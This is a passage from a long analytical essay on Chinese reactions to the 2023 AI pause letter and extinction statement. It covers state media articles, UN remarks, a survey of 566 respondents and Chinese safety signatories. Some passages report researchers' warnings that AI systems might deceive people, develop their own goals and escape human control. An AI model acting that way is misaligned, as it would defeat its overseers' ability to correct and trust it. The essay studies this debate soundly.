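It is hard to find a named Chinese executive or scholar who explicitly said in 2023 that the calls were meant to hamper China. Zhou, Jin, Zhang and the Tsinghua centre did not make this charge. The plainest accusation of an ulterior motive in the letter's first days came from Das in India, who accused Musk and the Chinese scientists who agreed with him.

The executives' silence is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States. Sheehan notes that American company heads often dominate the debate on AI policy, while their Chinese counterparts are less eager and less able to shape public argument. Some may have thought the letter was a trick without saying so. Users of Weibo or of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where many people write under pseudonyms, had less to lose, and it would be surprising if none of them connected the letter to Washington's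 decision six months earlier to cut off the best chips. But an anonymous post shows only that somebody had the idea. Chinese academics' views matter more, because they sit on government advisory bodies and officials consult them when making policy.

### American hegemony as an explanation

Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism and communication, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, came closer to voicing the suspicion than any company head did. They wrote *A Reshaped World?* for the Chinese *Journal of International Security Studies* after the release of GPT-4, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later published a translation. They write that the United States has launched a series of technology wars against China and formed alliances with Japan, South Korea and others to restrict Chinese development. They argue that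 Washington has always tied leadership in AI to maintaining American hegemony.

Their theory of power covers more than chips. They write that a country has technical power, but also institutional power, which it gains in the contest over international systems and standards, and discursive power, the ability to dominate what people say and think. Chatbots matter to them because whoever sets the algorithms can influence the answers, and users will hardly notice the ideology in those answers.

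This reasoning could easily lead to suspicion of a competitive motive. If safety rules are international standards, standards are a form of power, and the United States uses power over technology to preserve its hegemony, then an American call for safety rules must serve that hegemony too. Arcesati and Creemers (2024), two European specialists who analysed the translation in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, do not report that Huang and Yao drew that conclusion. The dangers they list from the article come from the technology and its owners: manipulated public opinion, leaks of government data, military uses, crime and mass unemployment.

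The step would also have fit poorly with the rest of the argument. Huang and Yao fear a world of AI haves and have-nots in which a few countries hold a monopoly, and they doubt that China can "overtake on the curve", Xi Jinping's phrase for using a new technology to pass the established leaders. If ChatGPT gives its American makers power over what people believe, then stopping those makers at GPT-4 benefits everyone else. The two scholars recommend that China build its own regional organisations and share training data and technology with other countries, to counter an American-led alliance of democracies.

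Arcesati observes that such pessimistic views have become more common in China since Washington began restricting advanced processors. That supports the idea that the export controls, more than anything in the letter, made some readers inclined to distrust it. But it is evidence that people would find the charge believable, not that they made it.

### Dong Ting on who defines the risk

*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), by the scholar Dong Ting, makes the fullest Chinese argument that warnings about AI serve competitive ends. China Daily published it on 13 September 2025, more than two years after the calls, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy put it on its website three days later. Dong observes that scientists and officials agree at conference after conference that AI might threaten human survival, but their countries then go back to competing.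 Dong asks why the countries would not unite to survive if the threat were truly existential.

Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. People could measure the blast and radiation of nuclear weapons and then design controls, but nobody can convince everyone whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. That leaves room for strategy and reverses the usual order: "we construct risk narratives first, then deduce technical threats". The American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes the companies that build them both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

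This claim is about what the American framing achieves, and it closely matches the suspicion that whoever defines the danger gets to write the rules. Dong does not mention the pause letter or the extinction statement, though the argument would plainly cover the latter. Dong does not single out the Americans either, arguing that Europe stresses ethics because it has expertise in regulation, that OpenAI and Anthropic each promote the kind of safety work they are good at, and that China's own slogan, that AI safety is a global public good, challenges Western dominance. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated institute, had used almost the same words as the title of a 2024 report in which it asked governments to fund safety tools and share them widely. If that proposal can be both sensible and useful to China, an American proposal that is useful to OpenAI can be sensible too.

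Some facts don't fit the theory well. By the time Dong wrote, Altman had turned against compulsory vetting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies profit from dwelling on the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, whose lecture in Shanghai opens the article, has given nearly the same warning since he left Google in 2023, and he is not selling a frontier model. Dong can reply that professions have interests too, and does say that computer scientists, philosophers and economists all raise their own value by the dangers they describe. But if everyone who gives a warning has an interest in it, the theory offers no way to distinguish an honest warning from a calculated one. The same suspicion would apply to Dong, a scholar of international strategy who concludes that AI risk is fundamentally a question of international strategy.

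Dong does not conclude that the dangers are invented, and considers technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards essential however people define the risk. Dong also considers cooperation indispensable, but would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another than seek a single global agreement. Dong wants the public to develop "risk immunity", the habit of asking whose interests a story about AI serves without being paralysed by the frightening ones. A reader with that habit could notice that Altman had signed the extinction statement and still ask whether it was true.

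## What Chinese state media and officials said

Dong's 2025 argument that warnings about AI serve competitive ends was general. On 14 June 2023, the state newspaper Global Times had already published an article that applied this argument to the extinction statement, alleging that the United States and Europe meant to hold back non-Western countries. Ten days earlier, it had published a Chinese scientist's defence of both the extinction statement and the pause letter, and in April two other state papers had carried articles supporting the letter.

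### What an article in a state newspaper counts for

The Party or the government controls all of these papers, but some carry more authority. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and its editorials convey the leadership's views to officials across the country. Commentaries from Xinhua, the state news agency, carry similar weight. A People's Daily editorial on the 2023 calls is hard to find.

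The articles that are easy to find appeared in less authoritative papers. The Party's propaganda department runs China Daily, mainly for foreign readers. Science and Technology Daily belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology. People's Daily owns Global Times, a tabloid with a nationalist reputation whose Chinese edition is called Huanqiu.

When such a paper publishes an opinion, its editors consider it safe to print, but the leadership doesn't necessarily share it. The papers published opposite views of the pause letter within days of each other, most likely because nobody in authority had told their editors which position to take.

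### Two papers for the pause

China Daily's comment of 3 April went further than many of the letter's Western supporters. It said it was time to press the "suspension button" on giant AI systems and called this the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. It presented the letter as a successor to the 2017 Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI research, and did not discuss who would gain from a pause.

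China Daily (2023) identifies iFlytek, Baidu and Zhou Hongyi's 360 as the technology companies that did not want a pause. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of iFlytek, told the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, that nobody can stop or reverse a technology once it advances, but she also wanted more work on safe and controllable AI. Baidu's Shen Dou said Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much, which was more advice to his own industry than a reply to the pause letter. Nobody in the report questioned the signatories' motives.

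In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, an opinion piece published in Science and Technology Daily on 13 April, Gong (2023) acknowledged the complaint that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers. Gong wrote that the letter "isn't perfect" but that its spirit was correct. OpenAI had said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and Gong replied that this point had come. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees the newspaper, was promising strong support for the AI industry. In February its minister, Wang Zhigang, had said the question about ChatGPT was how to handle it ethically and promote development while allowing for the technology's benefits and harms.

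Gong held the same position as the calls became more ambitious. On 31 May, *AI Development Needs Global Cooperation* (Gong, 2023) cited OpenAI's proposal for an international inspection authority, the European Union's draft AI law and China's own draft rules as examples of governments and companies facing the same problem. Gong did not object to the proposed authority, although it would have inspected Chinese laboratories.

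Geopolitics came up on 29 June, when *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (Gong, 2023) quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. Wang thought regulation was urgent but expected global cooperation to be hard, because some people in the United States were "hyping" a China threat with AI as a key battleground. He thought American rivalry was getting in the way of safety rules, which is almost the opposite of suspecting that the pause and extinction calls had a competitive motive. The article also approvingly quoted Sam Altman and Max Tegmark on cooperation.

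One journalist wrote all three articles, and they appeared in English, so they are limited evidence of the ministry's views. Their friendly tone may also be partly diplomacy aimed at foreigners. But Chinese readers could also read the case for a pause. On 12 May the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao published an interview in which Shen (2023) asked Zeng Yi, a signatory, why he thought a six-month pause was necessary.

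Fortune (2023) reported in April that the Economic Daily, another central newspaper, had also warned the industry against too much excitement about AI. According to Meyer, state media called for "an orderly market" with standards for disclosure. These warnings were about investors losing money, but they show that in April 2023 a Chinese paper could tell AI companies to calm down without appearing to help the Americans.

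### The accusation in Global Times

On 30 March, Global Times reported the views of two people on the pause, Zhou and Jin Xianmin, who both opposed it. The report also quoted some of the letter's questions. On 4 June it ran a version of Zeng (2023), *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, in which Zeng denied that the two calls were meant to impede AI's development. It later published *Be wary of AI regulation turning into a new tool for hegemony* (2023), by an unnamed research fellow at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that Western specialists generally connect with the Ministry of State Security.

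The fellow was reacting to Britain's announcement that it would host an AI summit, and to the United States and the European Union saying they were drawing up a voluntary code of conduct. The fellow argued that the Americans and Europeans claimed reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but openly intended to write the rules before China did. They wanted common standards among democracies, which treated technology from countries with other ideologies as a problem. Washington had already cut off China's access to advanced chips and planned to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The fellow concluded that the rules were another tool to "suppress or block technological progress in non-Western countries".

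Those who held this suspicion believed that whoever defines the danger of AI writes the rules, and they cited export controls as evidence that the United States intended to hold China back. Much of this evidence was sound. The United States had restricted chip exports to China, and in August 2023 President Biden signed an order restricting US investment in Chinese AI.

The fellow's complaint is weakest where it attributes the sentence about extinction to "the US and Europe". The Center for AI Safety published that statement, and private individuals signed it, including Zeng, an adviser to the Chinese government. The rest of the complaint is about the code and the summit, which were both government projects. But a voluntary code for Western companies would not have stopped a Chinese company from training any model, and Britain invited China to the summit.

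The fellow also acknowledged the danger, writing that AI is developing far faster than regulation and that unknown challenges call for more far-sighted frameworks. In the op-ed, the fellow asked Western countries to work through the United Nations and include developing countries, and did not mention the pause letter or Altman's licensing proposal.

This is an explicit accusation of a competitive motive, made in 2023 and directed partly at one of the three calls. But it is one outside contributor's opinion, and the newspaper had just published the opposing view, also as an outside contribution.

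Chinese state media sometimes discussed the advantages of writing the rules without expressing a grievance against the West. In June, Huanqiu, the Chinese edition of Global Times, covered the competition between Britain and France to lead on AI regulation. An expert said in the report that countries want to write the rules because doing so can bring them greater benefits.

*How will US weaponize AI for its technological hegemony?*, a Global Times column of 19 July 2023, called discussion of AI norms necessary and criticized only American lawmakers. It gave the example of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who wanted algorithms to align with American values.

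By the autumn, state media were mostly worried that China might be left out. China Daily made this complaint in September in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). On 31 October, in the same newspaper, Zhang Zhouxiang's *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* (2023) defended Britain's invitation to China against objections from Iain Duncan Smith, a member of parliament. After the summit, the state magazine Beijing Review published Liang's *Rules or barriers?* (2023), about who should make the rules for AI.

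Writers who thought the whole subject of AI safety was a trap would probably have advised China to stay out of AI rule-making, but others may have wanted China to take part because they distrusted those already involved. Robin Li of Baidu had given that reason in May, in the speech in which he warned of losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI quotes him as saying that only by first going up to the "cards table" could one obtain discourse power. Li saw rule-making as a contest and thought China should take part.

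### Zhang Jun's stop button

At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and condemned "a certain developed country" for seeking technological hegemony. This wording is from the Chinese government's English text, Zhang (2023), *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. The verbatim record in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023) has "pause button" and "certain developed countries" instead. Zhang spoke in Chinese, in which nouns usually don't show whether they are singular or plural.

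Neither version shows him endorsing the pause letter. He was asking for the ability to stop a system, which might never be used. But he also wanted testing throughout a system's life and measures to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and he said leading technology companies should avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences. In 2023 the leading companies were American, so this would have restricted OpenAI before Baidu.

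Zhang set out five principles. He mentioned the stop button under the second, on safety and controllability, and made his accusation of hegemony under the third, on fairness, while discussing developing countries' access to AI. He described a country that builds "exclusive small clubs", maliciously obstructs other countries' technological development and creates technological barriers. That closely describes the export controls, but not an open letter or a one-sentence statement. Concordia AI calls the accusation a common Chinese government criticism of the United States, so Zhang would probably have made it even if nobody had called for a pause.

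The "small clubs" may also have included groups that write rules. Earlier in the meeting, the British chair had said that AI should support freedom and democracy and had praised the Group of Seven's work on it, as had the Japanese minister. Zhang again opposed exclusive clubs under his fourth principle, along with "decoupling". His complaint therefore covered some Western rule-making as well as trade. The fellow in Global Times had criticized roughly the same things.

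Zhang said the hegemonic country acted with "various excuses", or "under different pretexts" in the UN record, but did not specify them. Washington's stated reason for the chip controls was national security, and Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both security and safety. A listener who already distrusted the safety calls could have included them among the pretexts, though Zhang gave little encouragement to do so. He thanked Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, for briefing the Council, and said their insights would help China understand AI.

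He did insist that countries be allowed to build systems of governance suited to their own conditions. An international inspectorate like the one OpenAI had proposed could conflict with that, whatever the motives behind it.

The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* led with the accusation, while Concordia AI's headline was about Chinese warnings of risk. Both accounts are accurate, but someone who saw only the first could easily conclude that Beijing had responded to a discussion of AI safety by denouncing it.

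### The limits Beijing set itself

Five days before Zhang spoke, the Cyberspace Administration had issued final rules for generative AI. The April draft had been strict, requiring generated content and training data to be truthful and accurate and giving providers three months to retrain a model after a report that it had produced banned content.

A language model produces probable text, so no developer could have guaranteed that everything it generated was true. Taken literally, the draft would have kept every chatbot off the Chinese market, a heavier burden on Baidu than anything in the pause letter. Meyer reported that shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell the day the draft came out.

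The July measures dropped both requirements. According to Concordia AI, they also appear to exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, and they contain more language favouring development. The regulator finished them in three months, compared with nine for its rules on deepfakes. The state planning commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology also signed them, though neither had signed the two previous major AI regulations. Concordia AI takes this as a sign of greater interest in development. In the same month, Premier Li Qiang promised support for companies such as Baidu and Alibaba.

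Neither version limited model size or training computation, and Concordia AI notes that the July measures do not address loss of control. The regulator was concerned mainly with what chatbots might tell the public. The rules therefore don't show that Beijing accepted the danger described in the extinction statement, but they do show that officials would burden their own companies while those companies were behind, and would ease the burden when they judged it too heavy. Officials would not accept a slowdown imposed from abroad.

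### Xi's warning in 2026

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, follows the same pattern as Zhang's speech. The text from China's Ministry of Commerce calls for AI to always remain under human control. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions. The target is plainer here than in Zhang's speech. The initiative came out one day after Washington closed the loophole for Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, though officials must have drafted most of it before then.

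Xi Jinping returned to both themes in July 2026, in his first in-person speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) traces the phrase about keeping AI under human control to a Chinese ethics document of 2021, so Beijing did not borrow it from the Western calls of 2023. Near the end of the speech, Xi went further, saying that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", governments must constantly refine measures to "forestall loss of control".

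In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of responses by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati describes this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts it proves concern about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Sheehan adds that Chinese officials also use "loss of control" for malfunctioning industrial systems. An essay in the Party's main theory journal that week treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's own judgement and power.

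In 2023 Zhang had criticized the United States under the theme of fairness. Xi put his criticism directly after the passage on keeping AI under human control, as part of the same point. He called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Sheehan reads this as a dig at the United States, and the target is again the security argument for restrictions. But Xi was now warning about real danger and about people who misuse the language of danger in the same passage. Two months later, Chinese officials applied the second warning to an American call to slow down.

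Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in the same collection that the tone changed because Chinese models were catching up. When they lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she argues, Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries. Zhou's claim that it was "too early to worry" also relied on the earlier lag. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

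## Chinese scientists who backed the calls

Xiaomeng Lu's explanation is that Beijing took the safety of the underlying models more seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier. This fits officials better than scientists, because Chinese researchers signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, when the country's laboratories were still well behind. Some of the signatories advised the government on AI, and one ran an academy that had built large models.

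### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute said on 31 March 2023 that someone had shared its open letter too early and that people had maliciously added false names. It vouched for the names at the top of the list, which include Zeng Yi's. The South China Morning Post interviewed several other signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Huang Tiejun, who headed the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed, according to Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

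The Center for AI Safety asks signatories to confirm their identity by email. The day after it released the extinction statement, TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported three Chinese signatories out of more than 370. More people signed afterwards. The table gives the signatories' posts, mostly as the Center lists them.

| Signatory | Post | What they signed |
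|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Both |
| Cai Hengjin | Professor of computer science, Wuhan University | Extinction statement, and almost certainly the pause letter |
| Huang Tiejun | Head of the Beijing Academy of AI; professor, Peking University | Pause letter |
| Alfonso Ngan | Associate dean of engineering, University of Hong Kong | Pause letter |
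| Chen Yongli | Founder of Edgenesis, a start-up working on internet-connected devices | Pause letter |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | Extinction statement |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua University | Extinction statement |
| Zhang Jianyi | Professor, Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Extinction statement |
| Qin Hongwei | Research director, SenseTime | Extinction statement |
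| Zhang Hongyi | Research scientist, ByteDance | Extinction statement |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive, Concordia AI | Extinction statement |
| Alvin Wang Graylin | China president, HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company | Extinction statement |

The center lists employers but not nationalities, so a ByteDance scientist may well work outside China. Qin is the most senior person on its list from a Chinese company then building a rival to ChatGPT, whereas the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all on it.

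None of these people signed on behalf of China, though a headline such as Deborah Yao's *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight* (2023) could give foreign readers that impression. Yao based it on Xi Jinping's call, at about the same time, for better security governance of data and AI, and she thought he was concerned with China's own security.

### What worried them

The people who spoke to the South China Morning Post had different fears. Cai thought AI was advancing so fast that "we only have a couple of years" before it went beyond human imagination, and said people could not simply pray that a stronger AI would keep its compassion for humans. He proposed evolving alongside it in the metaverse and coaching it to be good. A signatory named Zhang wanted a better system for coordinating the big companies' work on language models, and worried about jobs. Another signatory,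 Zhao, thought it was a dangerous sign that people were using ChatGPT to grade research papers about chatbots.

Ngan's university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it agreed on a policy. "We're not banning this forever," he said.

Nobody in the article mentioned chips, American power or the race between the two countries. Zhang said he disagreed with parts of the letter, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that other signatories did too. Some of the wording must have been awkward for a Chinese academic, since the letter said that decisions about AI must not fall to "unelected tech leaders" and warned of political disruption, "especially to democracy". The institute offers the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese, so Chinese readers without English had to rely on other people's accounts of it.

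Huang's concern was much older than the letter. In 2015 he wrote a hopeful article about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass the human one, but admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. Logogram finds the paper muddled, partly because it recommends developing human-like consciousness in one place and treats it as a threat in another. The paper is still good evidence that Huang did not get his worries from an American campaign.

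Zeng made his case to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023 as an invited expert, separately from the Chinese ambassador. He said AI risked causing human extinction because people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them and might need decades to find one. According to Concordia AI, he also doubted that current generative AI was really intelligent, since it lacked understanding. He still thought work on the problem should start early because solving it could take so long. He asked the Council to set up a working group on AI and to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons in human hands.

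Global Times published Zeng's remarks the next day, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The newspaper's column about the United States weaponising AI for hegemony carries the same date. MIRI, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that Beijing would cooperate, so the memo leaves out Chinese officials' hostile statements. Its quotations from scientists are still useful.

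Robin Li of Baidu signed neither call, as far as the public lists show, but in a speech on 26 May he, like the scientists, warned about losing control of AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to this risk by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted the countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules in the spirit of a "community of common destiny for humankind", one of Xi's foreign policy slogans. He thus presented a fear that many people associate with California as a natural part of Chinese diplomacy.

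### Altman and Hinton at a Beijing conference

On 10 June 2023, eleven days after the extinction statement, Huang's academy and Concordia AI co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment at the academy's annual conference. The speakers included Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed the extinction statement, and Stuart Russell, who had helped with the pause letter.

Altman called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment. Less than four weeks earlier, he had told the Senate that American leadership was critical. These positions are compatible, though a suspicious listener could have called them two-faced. A company can want to stay ahead and also want its competitors' models to be safe, especially if an accident in one country would harm others.

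The Chinese speakers discussed the problem on its merits. Huang said it would be hard to control something more intelligent than its makers, and thought people knew too little about building safe AI to end the discussion. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, talked with Russell about establishing international cooperation before an arms race began.

Russell also sat on the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which adapted his argument in *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell had asked Microsoft whether GPT-4 had developed its own goals, and the company replied that it did not have "the faintest idea".

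### From warnings to rules

In October 2023, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Russell and Yoshua Bengio in convening the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the participants thought AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They went well beyond the extinction statement's single sentence, and wanted governments to register models above a certain capability threshold, require outside audits, and agree on red lines that, if crossed, would lead to a system's termination.

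That is close to what Altman had proposed to the Senate. Registration is weaker than a licence, because an authority that registers a model may have no power to refuse it. But compulsory audits and termination would make up for much of that weakness, and the rules would apply to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* includes the participants' statement in English and Chinese.

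The same month, 24 authors published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Four were prominent Chinese academics: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. All 24 warned that autonomous systems might deceive people and irreversibly escape human control, which could end in human extinction. They asked governments to register the most advanced models and test them for dangerous capabilities, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

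Xue and Gao both sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Xue had chaired the ministry's advisory body when it published its 2021 ethics document. Matt Sheehan traces Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control to that document. Xue, at least, had therefore helped get such ideas into official language before co-writing the paper.

The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October, while this was happening, but these scientists continued to back the calls. They probably would not have asked for a registration system based on capabilities if they had seen safety rules as the next stage of the same policy. They may still have resented the controls while thinking the rules necessary.

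### Why China signed at Bletchley

China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI attended.

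Signing committed Beijing to little, since the declaration did not limit training or require any company to submit to inspection. Refusing would have left the subject to others. Wu seems to have had several aims. In his speech, he said AI must remain under human control, asked for a stronger voice for developing countries, and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced two weeks earlier.

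So the signature shows that Beijing was willing to endorse a Western-led warning about frontier AI, but it is weak evidence of how worried its leaders were. It is still hard to reconcile with a settled official belief that such warnings were a trap, because a government that believed this would have had little reason to sign one, even to be included in the discussions.

### Did any of them answer the charge?

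Zeng came closest to answering the charge that the calls were meant to stop China, but in his Global Times article of 4 June he was defending them against a general complaint about stopping progress. The research fellow at a Beijing think tank made the charge about China in the same newspaper ten days later, and a direct reply from any of the scientists is hard to find.

They may have stayed silent because they encountered the accusation too rarely to bother with it, or because they preferred not to argue about American intentions in public, where defending foreigners brings a Chinese academic little benefit. After co-signing two foreign appeals, Zeng went on speaking and publishing in state newspapers.

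Huang's academy had developed some of China's first large language models, and the pause would have left it free to continue. He gave up nothing by signing, so his signature is weaker evidence that he was willing to make sacrifices for a pause. But he also had no reason to see the letter as an attack on his own laboratory.

### Statements for foreigners?

Some Westerners, in turn, have suspected that Chinese talk of AI risk is for show. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank in Washington, told a congressional hearing he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. He worried that America would slow down while China carried on.

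Logogram argues that the statements in its essay are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners, because most are in Chinese and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while machines were still rudimentary. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, so he had something to gain from the warning, but his customers were in China.

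The extinction statement, Zeng's remarks in New York, the Ditchley meeting and Wu's speech were all aimed at least partly at foreigners. The domestic record includes Huang's 2015 article, Zeng's interview in Wenhui Bao and a questionnaire that Zeng's colleagues sent to 566 people across China. This record makes it unlikely that Huang or Zeng invented their fears for an international audience, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity for people whose only known contribution is a signature.

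Logogram has a subtler suspicion that some experts talk about safety to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. That seems more likely the later they contributed and the less they added. Spending on safety research is a better test of commitment than speeches, and Huang does poorly on it, because his academy has not produced much of that research. Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, has done far more, including some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

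### A Chinese safety institute

Several of the signatories and their allies now have an organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leading figures include Yao, Xue and Zeng. It launched publicly in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, and describes itself as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea partly to Huang's academy. At the academy's June 2024 conference, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, raised the idea.

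They also think that the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, by including senior Chinese figures, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. If they are right, a warning that the research fellow saw as a tool against China gave Chinese scientists more influence with their own government.

The association is weaker than the foreign institutes it was modelled on. The British and American institutes test advanced systems themselves, while the Chinese one is a network of existing bodies, some of which run tests, and mainly represents China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues believe the government backs it mainly to take part in those discussions, while economic growth remains the priority at home. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

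Most of the group has continued to warn of extreme risks. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng joined Tegmark at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders held on the existential risks of AI, where Zeng said there was still no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a further declaration in London. The declaration focused on preventing AI-enabled attacks from causing society-wide harm.

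Huang has moved further from the pause. In a mid-2025 interview, he said the right response to the risks was to speed up defences, not slow down the technology. Nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, he said, when they could build a stronger shield. He didn't disown his signature, and pausing development for six months is different from weakening the technology. But by then a pause would have hurt Chinese laboratories more than in 2023, because they were closer to the frontier, and he didn't say whether that had affected his view.

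Huang also claimed in the interview that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Still, the claim shows that Huang remembered the letter as having held back an American company.

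## How common the suspicion was

Few if any polls in 2023 appear to have asked Chinese people why they thought Westerners wanted a pause. Existing surveys asked whether people supported one. Their results still limit how common the suspicion could have been, since people who think a pause is a trick are unlikely to support it.

### Zeng's survey of April 2023

Two Beijing research centres led by Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter, put a questionnaire about it online within days. By 4 April, six days after the letter reached the press, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered anonymously. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence published the answers as percentages, which convert almost exactly into whole people:

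| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems above GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| No pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

In total, 187 people supported one pause or the other, 14 more than opposed them. The centre did not account for another 39 people, enough to reverse that lead, so the two sides were about level.

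The people who expected no effect could be counted on either side. Counting them as opponents brings that side to 340 people, or 60%. But a person can want a pause and doubt that six months would achieve much, as Zeng did. In May he told Shen that six months was only a proposal and that trying it was much better than making no preparations, but that it would not be long enough to think through the risks and guard against them.

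If nobody voted for a pause they thought was a trick, the 187 supporters did not hold the suspicion, and at most 379 people, or 67%, could have. The reasons the centre published suggest that the true number was far lower. People who opposed a pause, or expected nothing from it, wrote that large models do more good than harm, that China should govern AI and keep developing it, that nobody could really stop the research, or that the models were overrated. Some thought the state should put less of its investment into them. None of the published reasons was about what the Americans might gain. The respondent who called the pause "just a show" came closest, but the remark does not make clear whose show it was or what it was for.

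Among the reasons for a pause, the centre lists only one concern about rivalry between nations, which it attributes to 0.15% of participants. One of the 566 participants would be 0.18%, while 0.15% would be one in about 667, so the centre may have used another total, such as the number of comments, or made an error. The figure probably represents a single person, who was worried about the race and did not accuse anyone of rigging it.

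The absence of this suspicion from the comments is only limited evidence that it was rare. The centre didn't ask about motives, so it recorded only what people volunteered, and it published only a summary of the comments. The lead author had signed the letter and had little to gain from publicising a remark that he had helped an American scheme. However, he did publish a result in which more people rejected the letter's request than accepted it.

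The respondents were also unusually close to the field, and many probably got the survey link from colleagues or friends. Some 92% already knew about large models, and 85% said they used products based on them often or occasionally, though most Chinese companies had yet to release a chatbot. They may have been more suspicious than the public, because they had more reason to resent the chip controls, or less suspicious, because they were more likely to know foreign researchers.

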